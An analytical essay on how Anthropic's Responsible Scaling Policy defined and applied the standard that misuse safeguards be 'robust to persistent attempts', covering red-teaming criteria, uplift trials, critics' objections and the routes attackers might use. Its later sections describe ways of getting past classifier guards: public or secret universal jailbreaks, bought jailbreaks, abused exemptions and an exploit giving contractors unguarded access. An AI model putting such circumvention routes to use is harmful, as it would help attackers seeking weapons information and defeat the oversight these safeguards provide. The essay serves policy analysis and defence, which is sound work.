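# What "robust to persistent attempts" means as a test of AI misuse safeguards

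## What does the phrase require, and where does it come from?

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy that describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, manages catastrophic risks from its own systems. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

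From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed the company to offer the public a model that might help people build weapons of mass destruction only if its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The phrase doesn't specify who is making the attempts, how long they persist, or how often they may succeed.

### Thresholds and safeguards

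Anthropic first applied the test in May 2025, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). That version sets capability thresholds, levels of ability fixed in advance at which Anthropic considers its existing protections too weak. It also specifies the stronger safeguards Anthropic must then have in place, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025, and ASL-3 is the next level up.

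Anthropic must run a full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one it assessed. Version 2.2 defines this as a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. The company must then make a case that the model falls well short of each threshold. If it cannot do so for a threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

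The relevant misuse threshold is CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them. Anthropic explains in an appendix that it judges this by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist expertise. Anthropic admits that it is unsure how to choose a specific cut-off, and it works from a confidential list of capabilities of concern. No other threshold in version 2.2 requires the ASL-3 protections against misuse, so the "capability" in the phrase means, in practice, help with these weapons.

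Researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other tools provide. Anthropic measures uplift in controlled trials, and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a helpful-only model, a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25 per cent. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times, and those with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, or 1.7 times.

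Anthropic set the threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times. Opus 4 scored below it, but the margin of error, 13 points either way, was wide enough to include it. Every participant also made critical errors. Anthropic still put Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, making it the first model to face the "robust to persistent attempts" test, but said in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

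ASL-3 consists of a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The phrase "robust to persistent attempts" is part of the Deployment Standard, which covers misuse of a model by the people who have access to it, mostly customers. The Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A thief with the weights could run Claude on other machines without Anthropic's safeguards. The Security Standard uses a different phrase, "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

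The two halves still depend on each other. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that a developer may be unable to pass the misuse test if it publishes the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without moderation, because fine-tuning probably removes safeguards easily. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the Security Standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it is concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft.

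A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works across most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new trick for every question. Many jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, so Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reserves the term "highly effective" for universal jailbreaks that leave answers about as accurate and detailed as they would be without safeguards.

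Anthropic's main defence is the classifier guard, a separate AI system that checks inputs and outputs in real time and blocks harmful exchanges. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt by staff or outsiders to break such defences, to measure and improve them. Remediation is the repair that follows, such as retraining a classifier guard on examples that resemble a discovered jailbreak.

### The sentence and its seven criteria

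When a model needs the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic undertakes in version 2.2 to evaluate whether its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show that they do, it must satisfy seven criteria:

1. Threat modelling: a compelling case that the company has mapped the threats, and the routes to catastrophic misuse, well enough. It must also commit to revising the map.
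2. Defence in depth: a series of defensive layers, each built to catch attempts that slip past the one before.
3. Red-teaming: tests demonstrating that realistic attackers are very unlikely to get a steady supply of seriously useful help.
4. Rapid remediation: evidence that Anthropic will find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system as a whole from meaningfully adding to an adversary's power to do catastrophic harm.
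5. Monitoring: a statement, made in advance, of what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range, and a process for reviewing that evidence regularly.
6. Trusted users: criteria for sharing a less guarded version with vetted users, under other controls that give equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments: documentation of how the model will meet the other criteria on a partner's platform, where the safeguards may differ.

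Most of this list concerns preparation and process. The red-teaming criterion comes closest to describing the attempts themselves and what it would mean to withstand them. Anthropic has to demonstrate that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" would be "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently elicit" certain information from any system open to general users. This means information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools. Each of the quoted qualifiers can change whether the same red-team result meets the criterion.

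Testers need access and resources similar to those of realistic attackers. Breaking the safeguards with privileges that no terrorist would have, such as unmoderated fine-tuning, does not show that they fail, and if realistic attackers have months, the safeguards have not been shown to work just because an amateur gives up after an afternoon. The definition of CBRN-3 assumes funding and up to a year of work, which would be a natural standard here too, but Anthropic does not include it in the criterion.

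The text does not give a number for "highly unlikely" or specify whether it applies to a single attacker or to all attackers together. The difference is large. If each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success, success is highly unlikely for any one of them, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attackers succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attackers are not independent either, since one person who posts a working jailbreak makes it available to everyone who finds the post.

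"Consistently elicit" excludes isolated leaks, in which an attacker extracts one forbidden answer and is then blocked. The attacker would have to extract a series of answers, though the policy does not specify how many or over what period.

The last qualifier depends on which tools count as the baseline. If "other available tools" include rival models with weaker safeguards, then each poorly safeguarded model a competitor releases makes the test easier for Anthropic to pass. Anthropic avoided that reading in May 2025 by measuring added harm against the tools of 2023. The adverbs also differ. A model triggers the standard when it can "significantly" help a novice, but its safeguards fail the red-teaming criterion only if the leaked information "greatly" increases an attacker's ability, and the remediation criterion uses "meaningfully" for that increase. Anthropic may not have intended three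 different thresholds, but under a literal reading, a system could leak enough to help significantly and still pass the red-team test.

In a footnote to the criterion, Anthropic declines to set the hours of red-teaming, the level of access or the pass mark. It says a principled pass mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond. This is reasonable, because a jailbreak that takes a skilled person a week to find does little damage if Anthropic closes it the next day, but could do a great deal if it stays open for months. However, an outsider cannot tell from the policy whether a given red-team result is a pass. That judgement belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, the judgement of either one prevails. In May 2025, Anthropic interpreted the criterion in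 largely qualitative terms, as requiring it to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm.

On paper, version 2.2 required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not make the required showing. It could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or substituting a weaker model in the dangerous domain. If those were not enough, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. The one exception applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own requirements, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

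### From version 2.0 to version 3.4

The phrase entered the RSP with version 2.0, on 15 October 2024. The original 2023 policy prescribed particular safeguards and a red-team test in which world-class experts had to try, and fail, to extract dangerous information. In the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic called the new ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The company now set a standard and the requirements for showing that it had met it, rather than detailing technical and operational measures, so that the safeguards could change as understanding improved.

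Around the same time, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the safeguards it was planning. It described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact, and procedures for detecting and patching jailbreaks. By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" the after-the-fact monitoring because it had not found the results actionable enough to make them a priority. An outcome standard allows this change if the remaining layers still deliver the outcome, whereas a fixed list of controls would have had to be formally amended to avoid a breach.

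Two revisions in 2025 made no recorded change to the Deployment Standard. Version 2.1 (31 March) added a higher weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help state programmes. Version 2.2 (14 May) changed which insiders the Security Standard covers.

The next rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, contains neither the words "robust to persistent attempts" nor the seven criteria. Anthropic replaced them with a table that lists capability thresholds, the company's own planned mitigations, and its recommendations for the whole industry. It also replaced CBRN-3 with a threshold called "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". The new threshold still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the weapons must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and it no longer covers radiological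 and nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in that month's Risk Report that it narrowed the focus because knowledge, which a model can supply, does much more to speed up chemical and biological weapons, while access to materials is the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons.

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026. They dealt with the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, and with the rules for risk reports and outside review. The row on non-novel weapons has the same wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, effective 8 July, as the latest.

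### Which wording binds Anthropic

Anthropic's own commitment is now in the middle column of the table, which says the company "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's list of these protections includes classifier guards "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" (its first generation of such guards), access controls for users with exemptions, red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks), and threat intelligence. The specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. Anthropic expects to carry out this part of the policy whatever its competitors do.

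Under the stricter standard in the third column, a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its weights. The developer will probably need a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The two adverbs serve roughly the same purpose as "consistently" in the old red-teaming criterion, since a trick that works only once, or only for a day, would not count as reliable or sustained.

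This wording is a recommendation, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the third column "unilaterally and unconditionally". For non-novel weapons, it expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting. It separates the columns because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe.

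The recommendations become obligations in one scenario. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must have a strong argument along these lines. Without one, it must delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The new binding commitment compares the safeguards with an earlier set of safeguards, rather than with attackers as the old standard did. If attackers improve while the classifier guards stay exactly as strong as the first generation, Anthropic will have kept its commitment on the guards even though protection has weakened. The recommendation, which does not bind Anthropic, would capture that decline because it concerns how hard the safeguards currently are to get round.

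Anthropic still uses the phrase, but as a description. Its February 2026 Risk Report defines ASL-3 models as those with safeguards "corresponding to the goal of being robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, and describes the safeguards in an appendix as ones that "aim to be" robust in this way. The report places every model it covers under version 3 of the policy, including those released under version 2.2. Falling short of a goal does not trigger the restrictions that applied under the earlier text when Anthropic failed to make the required showing. Its remaining duty is mostly to report. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, discuss whether it believes it is meeting its own recommendations where they are relevant, and either keep its practices in line with what it has described or disclose noteworthy departures. In February it judged that it met the recommendation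 on non-novel weapons, but remained highly uncertain whether its models had reached the threshold.

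## How has Anthropic interpreted the phrase, and can the standard be failed?

Anthropic published its interpretation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, in the opening section of the Deployment Safeguards Report. The report is the public version of an internal assessment that the policy requires. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the phrase has more than one reasonable reading and explains which one it chose.

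### The two-part test

Anthropic first rules out a numerical target. It says there are no solid real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk, because nobody has yet established empirically that AI helps individuals build and use CBRN weapons. Nor can anyone yet say with confidence how likely such a catastrophe is or how much damage to expect from it.

It adopts a two-part, "largely qualitative" test instead of a number. Anthropic must identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and deploy these weapons, then put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

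Anthropic supports this reading by pointing out that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. It describes the standard as a promise to solve this technical problem. It concludes that it has kept the promise, because attackers now find it significantly harder to develop or obtain a universal jailbreak for weapons information.

Anthropic also considers two stricter readings and rejects both. The first would require it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that may be far harder to block. The second would require its safeguards to be 100 per cent effective against the threats it has identified. Anthropic says the policy sets no standard that strict, and that the criteria on remediation and monitoring allow for attacks that get past the defences. It adds that the policy calls for risk governance to be "proportional"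 and "iterative", and that extraordinarily restrictive measures would conflict with this approach if their drawbacks outweighed their benefits and they drew effort away from its other work on risk.

The point about remediation is sound, because a company required to repair jailbreaks quickly cannot also be required to ensure that none ever works. The appeal to "proportional" and "iterative" is weaker. Both words come from the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), where "proportional" means matching safeguards to the danger a model poses, with the most stringent ones for the riskiest models. The policy adds that this avoids hindering progress unnecessarily, which helps Anthropic's case. But ASL-3 was the stringent tier, so proportionality is an odd reason to read it leniently. "Iterative" means that Anthropic will measure its models regularly and adjust their safeguards,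 which leaves open how strong the safeguards must be at any given time.

The introduction has a third adjective, "exportable", meaning that other companies should be able to adopt the policy. Anthropic does not quote it in its argument. This requirement counts against the wording "significant obstacles", because two companies could apply it to the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

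The argument against numbers also doesn't rule out a pass mark for any of the ways Anthropic measures its safeguards in the same report. Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe without statistics on bioterrorism, but Anthropic can still measure how hard its safeguards are to break. It counts the hours that red-teamers needed and forecasts how often a working public jailbreak will be available. It also applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and blocked 99.7 per cent of them.

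Anthropic has since become more willing to put figures on the risk itself. In February 2026 it introduced its Risk Reports, which it said would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition's estimates for a catastrophe caused by novel biological weapons run from 1 in 20,000 per decade to 1 in 50. That range spans a factor of 400, so Anthropic was right to doubt that it could be precise, but it evidently can state a rough figure and reason from it.

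### Readings between perfection and an obstacle

Rejecting perfection does not get Anthropic to "significant obstacles", because many standards lie between the two. It could, for example, have set:

- **A limit on effort.** The safeguards pass if skilled testers with realistic access and a fixed number of hours fail to find a highly effective universal jailbreak. The 2023 policy's expert red-team test worked along these lines.
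- **A limit on availability.** The safeguards pass if the public has access to such a jailbreak for no more than a stated share of the time. This allows for breaches, but counts against a company that is slow to repair them.
- **A limit on uplift.** The safeguards pass if novices using the best known jailbreak do no better at a dangerous task than novices who have only the internet.

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a small uplift trial in which 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak on it. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, and the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed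 a modest effect, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the model as much. Still, Anthropic could have failed this test, and it would have known beforehand what result counted as failure.

The remediation criterion does not count against any of these standards, since they all tolerate some successful attacks. It is also hard to call them disproportionate, because Anthropic was already collecting most of the evidence they need. Anthropic argues against the two most extreme readings and then adopts its own, without discussing these standards.

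Anthropic could have published a provisional pass mark and a date for revising it, though any figure would have been partly a guess. The right pass mark depends on Anthropic's monitoring and response times, and in May 2025 it had not yet run these safeguards on a public model.

### A weaker test than the red-teaming criterion

The policy's red-teaming criterion already set an intermediate standard, requiring that attackers be "highly unlikely" to "consistently elicit" seriously useful information. Safeguards can meet that standard but fail the "significant obstacles" one, or the reverse, because the red-teaming criterion is about what attackers obtain rather than the obstacles they face.

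Suppose a new classifier guard raises the work needed to find a universal jailbreak from one hour to 50. Most people would call that a significant obstacle, but an attacker with a year to spend, as the definition of CBRN-3 assumes, might still be likely to get through. If so, the safeguards fail the red-teaming criterion. Fifty hours is a realistic figure. Anthropic uses it to explain its bug bounty, where the top reward of $26,000 works out at $520 an hour for a skilled red-teamer. A novice would presumably need longer and might be caught first, but the two-part test does not measure the attacker's chances.

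The two-part test is also narrower than the red-teaming criterion, which applies to seriously useful information of any kind. It covers only the paths that Anthropic considers most likely. Anthropic says its reading does not require strong assurance against attackers who need only a little help from the model, or who take a different approach to CBRN weapons from the ones it has focused on. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the first classifier guards covered only biological weapons, although the company was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats.

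The first half of the test is whether Anthropic chose the right paths. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal. It says that publishing them could encourage attempts at misuse, which is a good reason for secrecy.

As far as the published argument shows, Anthropic judged the safeguards by the weaker two-part test. The seven criteria may still apply in full if that test only interprets the overall sentence, and Anthropic does list its evidence for each criterion in an appendix. But the entry for red-teaming just refers the reader to the test results, and Anthropic never says in the report that they meet the "highly unlikely" bar. It calls several secondary routes "unlikely", such as buying a jailbreak on the black market or abusing a trusted user's account. For the main route, a publicly known universal jailbreak, it predicts that working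 examples will "rarely be available". These judgements may well be correct, but they are less demanding than the wording of the criterion.

### What would count as failure?

The monitoring criterion could have settled whether the standard can be failed, since it required Anthropic to "prespecify empirical evidence" of acceptable risk. If Anthropic had specified definite levels, anyone could have checked later evidence against them to see whether the safeguards had fallen short.

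What Anthropic specified was a list of seven things to watch:

- changes to its threat models
- whether each product still has its safeguards
- whether they work equally well across products
- the public availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks
- leaks of trusted users' credentials
- gaps in what the classifiers cover
- whether the bug bounty pays enough to compete with the black market

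Anthropic did not set a level for any of them. If the company learns of a "meaningful change" that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer must investigate and take appropriate corrective action within 30 days. The company must also reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

The 30-day deadline is the firmest part of the plan. Anthropic describes the possible responses as illustrations "rather than commitments". If it finds "excessive public exploits", for instance, or learns that jailbreaking takes minimal effort, it may add layers of defence or use stronger classifiers. It does not say how many exploits would be excessive. The examples do not include withdrawing the model, which was the last resort under version 2.2.

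The closest thing to a numerical level is Anthropic's forecast of how often public jailbreaks will be available. If they are far more common than Anthropic expects, it thinks it will very likely notice and be able to "consider costly remediations". So a badly wrong forecast would prompt a discussion but would not establish that the safeguards had failed.

Individual jailbreaks don't show whether Anthropic has failed the standard either. The safeguards look strong if outside testers find no jailbreaks, but a reported jailbreak is taken as a sign that the bug bounty works, and Anthropic retrains the classifiers and expects them to improve. This is a normal way to treat security flaws, and companies would be discouraged from looking for flaws if a single reported one meant failing the standard. Slow repair would be better evidence of failure, since the remediation criterion requires prompt fixes.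 Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that attacks on a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to address. It sets no maximum, so a jailbreak that went unfixed for two months would not miss any published deadline.

Still, some evidence would show that safeguards had failed the standard as Anthropic interprets it. Anthropic defined its goal by contrast with a time when almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. If a highly effective universal jailbreak circulated openly for months and novices could use it, that situation would have returned, and nobody could plausibly claim that significant obstacles remained.

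Less extreme results are harder to judge. A skilled attacker might need ten hours instead of 50, or a good jailbreak might be publicly available one day in three. Anthropic could call either result a pass or a failure without contradicting anything it has published. Safeguards can therefore fail the standard, but in most realistic cases Anthropic decides whether they have.

### Who decides

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision. Anthropic required them, before going ahead, to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. They also had to share the safeguards report and any feedback, but they did not need either body's approval.

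The policy also provided for an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have found that Anthropic had failed to write a safeguards report, but had no mandate to find that the safeguards were too weak. Anthropic said it would aim to clarify unintended ambiguities in the next policy update. That update, version 3.0, dropped the phrase "robust to persistent attempts".

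Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, objected to this arrangement before Anthropic had applied the standard. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), he accepted that the exact safeguards are hard to work out in advance, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to promise a convincing case instead. But he argued that this makes the procedure for judging the case very important, and that the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by two executives. He wanted strong third-party auditing. He also doubted that the policy would pass the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. A policy passes if it would be sufficient even at a company whose leaders did not share Anthropic's concerns.

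A reader commented on the same post that someone at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, considered the new policy weaker and vaguer than the original. Another comment agreed that the deployment standard had become weaker, and described the changes as fairly small but said the new standard "doesn't feel very meaningful".

An Anthropic employee replied to Stein-Perlman that no third party could currently carry out such an audit, and called it a "fabricated option". A commenter from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disagreed in part. The commenter said that METR was short of capacity, but that the bigger limit was companies' willingness to share access and information, and that companies could do substantially more to support outside evaluation.

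Anthropic's later conduct supports METR's position. In October 2025, five months after launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic completed a report on the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model (Anthropic, 2025). It asked METR to review the report, as a pilot for a possible accountability process, and published the review. Sabotage by a model is a different risk from misuse by its users, but the Deployment Safeguards Report covered the same model and had no such review attached.

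Stein-Perlman has also moved somewhat closer to Anthropic's position. In a later edit to his comments, about the security half of ASL-3, he wrote that committing to particular safeguards in advance would waste resources and that more general commitments were better, although strong ones would need external auditing. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he thought Anthropic had published decent evidence that its safeguards were "pretty robust", but "not a full valid safety case", meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. He also found it unclear whether the companies' safeguards were running all the time. He therefore criticises the case made for the safeguards more than the safeguards themselves, and he considers this kind of misuse a smaller problem than stolen model weights or misaligned AI.

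Mowshowitz's broader objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is that if a company only has to convince itself with a safety case, it can always do so when the release matters enough. He was writing about the "strong argument" in version 3.0, and he thinks the earlier ASL system constrained Anthropic more. But the objection also applies to the May 2025 decision, because Anthropic's executives were judging their own company's case.

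Mowshowitz acknowledges that the alternative, a government veto over releases, could give the government leverage over companies for other purposes. He also accepts, for now, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from non-novel weapons is low. Attackers need a jailbreak, Anthropic can monitor them, and the few people who want to cause this kind of harm are mostly unsophisticated. This conclusion relies partly on capable attackers being rare, so someone can accept it without thinking that the safeguards would withstand a capable and persistent attacker.

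In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. He thinks it should request one next time.

### When the bar became public

Critics can also object to the timing. Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the launch, so it did not invent the measures to suit Opus 4. But it did not specify in those plans how well the layers of defence would have to work. Anthropic first said publicly that "significant obstacles" would be enough when it announced that it had put them in place. The published record does not show whether Anthropic set this standard before testing the safeguards or afterwards, when it knew they met it.

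Anthropic can answer that it was acting early. It had decided to use the new protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, partly to start learning from them. It also warned that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". A company looking for the easiest way to satisfy its own rules would probably not behave this way.

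However, Anthropic also said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so the standard was binding under version 2.2, and judging it unmet could have delayed the model's release. Anthropic's employees were therefore choosing an interpretation that affected whether their own company could launch a major product on time.

In discussing later changes to Anthropic's risk thresholds, Mowshowitz says a company should be able to relax its rules when it has good evidence, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks it should need much stronger grounds when a decision is pending, because people rationalise when they are rushing to release something. He still thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far. Choosing a lenient reading of an unclear rule at launch carries the same danger as relaxing a clear one. Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion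 by including a pass mark, even a non-binding one, in the plans it published in October 2024.

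## Which attackers does the standard assume?

Someone who wants to build a weapon with Claude's help needs to know enough biology or chemistry to ask useful questions, judge the answers and do the practical work. They also need to be able to get past the safeguards. A person may have one skill without the other, like a virologist who doesn't know how to write a jailbreak or a skilled jailbreaker who has never worked in a laboratory. The phrase "robust to persistent attempts" doesn't distinguish between these skills, and Anthropic sets a level only for the scientific one.

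### The attacker's skills and resources

The CBRN-3 threshold describes people with basic technical backgrounds, but the Deployment Standard does not specify how skilled they are at jailbreaking. The closest guidance in version 2.2 is in the rules for measuring a model's capabilities, where Anthropic commits to considering the resources of a realistic attacker, such as "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". (Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.) If Anthropic assumes that attackers can use expert prompting when it measures the danger, it should assume the same when it tests the safeguards. On that reading, the assumed attacker is a beginner in biology who has, or can hire, an expert's skill with AI models.

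Anthropic tested roughly this combination in its 24-person uplift trial, when it gave beginners a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak. It also helped anyone who reported errors with the tool, and gave this group three days instead of two because of early technical problems. The group still did no better than the internet-only group, and the extra day makes that result more convincing. However, a real attacker working with an expert could ask for a new jailbreak when the old one gave poor answers.

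A public challenge on earlier classifiers tested the opposite combination. Skilled jailbreakers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader scored their attempts against a list of details a good answer should contain. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. An attacker without specialist knowledge has no such grader and may not notice that a fluent answer leaves out a crucial step. The results therefore probably overstate what a jailbreaker with little knowledge of chemistry could achieve alone.

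Anthropic is vaguer about resources. It assumes that attackers have funding and up to a year, and that they may work in groups, but it doesn't specify a sum or a group size. The red-teaming criterion covers "generally accessible systems", so the attacker starts with the same kind of account as any other customer.

### Attackers outside the standard

In version 2.2, Anthropic describes both halves of ASL-3 as protection against "non-state adversaries". State weapons programmes fall under the higher CBRN-4 threshold, for which Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards that it had not yet defined. But according to WDBO, a US radio station, the misuse that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 included state-sponsored groups using Claude to spread propaganda.

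The other exclusions differ between the two halves. The Security Standard does not cover theft by state-sponsored hackers who specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic leaves out the hackers and the non-state groups because it expects further tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm.

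The Deployment Standard has no such list. It covers employees as well as customers, so it still applies if an engineer with regular access to the weights asks Claude for help with a weapon, even though that engineer is outside the Security Standard. Anthropic instead limits the Deployment Standard by type of attempt. When it activated the protections, Anthropic said they were not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

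In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic excluded the ten or so state-backed groups from its definition of dangerous misuse and planned to consider them at higher safety levels. Version 2.2 has no such exception for misuse, so on a literal reading these groups are among the non-state adversaries that the deployment safeguards must withstand.

### How the red-team test changed

Version 1.0 was also much more specific about who should test the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that "world-class experts collaborating with prompt engineers" should be unable to extract information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse, even after attacking the deployed model thoroughly. It expected at least "many dozens of hours" of this work on each topic by specialists in the threat, not students or people with only general expertise. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic promised not to deploy models that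 showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" under such testing, and contrasted this with merely promising to test them.

That test set both skills at their highest level. Version 2 refers only to attackers with "realistic access levels and resources", and drops the experts and the minimum hours.

The assumed attacker therefore became less knowledgeable about weapons. Whether they became weaker in other respects depends on what counts as realistic. A realistic attacker might hire a prompt engineer, and one with a year to spend could work far longer than many dozens of hours. Anthropic aimed both versions at non-state attackers, who remained the people it most wanted to stop, but it gave up a safety margin. If world-class experts fail to extract anything useful, beginners will almost certainly fail too. A test built around realistic attackers has no such margin, so its value depends on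 how accurately the tester guesses who those attackers are.

One argument for the change is that experts can recognise and use hints that would mean nothing to a beginner, so a model could fail the 2023 test by leaking information that only experts could exploit. Anthropic had already mentioned an alternative in 2023, which was to run trials comparing people with and without the model, all with about as much expertise as real attackers.

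In practice, Anthropic has continued to use skilled jailbreakers. It has published less about weapons experts attacking a model with its safeguards in place. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned Claude Opus 4 over three days, but Anthropic presents the exercise as evidence about the model's abilities rather than its safeguards.

### Seven routes to help from Claude

Anthropic's Deployment Safeguards Report lists seven ways an attacker might get substantial help from Claude. Anthropic considers a publicly known jailbreak the most likely. People can readily find such a jailbreak by searching the internet, so the attacker needs no skill at jailbreaking. Many exist for AI models without classifier guards.

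Anthropic expects public jailbreaks to be rare for Claude because they are hard to find and few people have a reason to look, since the safeguards block only a narrow range of topics and people with legitimate work in those areas can apply for an exemption. It also expects to find and fix most public jailbreaks quickly, and expects that fixing one will help block others. It forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than 10–20% of days.

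Attackers might instead find a jailbreak themselves and keep it secret. In 2025 Anthropic called this unlikely, because the attackers would have to find it well before the bug-bounty hunters, red-teamers and hobbyists who were also searching. This argument works only if the others are likely to find the same jailbreak. By February 2026, Anthropic called it "plausible" that attackers would do this. It now argued that even fairly extensive red-teaming finds few universal jailbreaks, and that most of them seem to make Claude's answers significantly worse. Many also exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak may also close an unknown one.

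An attacker could buy a secret jailbreak, perhaps on the black market, only if several unlikely things happened together. Someone would have to find it before other searchers did and sell it only to people who would not report it. The attacker would have to be one of those few buyers and accept a greater risk of detection. Sellers could instead legally claim a reward from Anthropic, whose top reward for a universal jailbreak had risen from $26,000 to $45,000 by February 2026. But attackers with funding could offer more, and an accomplice who shared their aims could give them the jailbreak for free.

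An attacker could avoid jailbreaking by abusing a trusted user's exemption from the classifier guards. They might pose as a legitimate customer or steal a real customer's access key. Anthropic thought this unlikely in 2025 because it vets these customers by hand, sets security requirements for them, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys. In February 2026 it still called this unlikely, "though not implausible", and said it expected to grant more exemptions. One life sciences company could already use up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to serve models without the guards to any number of authorised users on classified US government networks.

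Vetting does not help when people get unguarded access by other means. Mowshowitz describes two such cases in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, a small number of contractors used an exploit to get a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. In the other, Anthropic left the biological classifiers off for roughly 50,000 contractors for almost a year.

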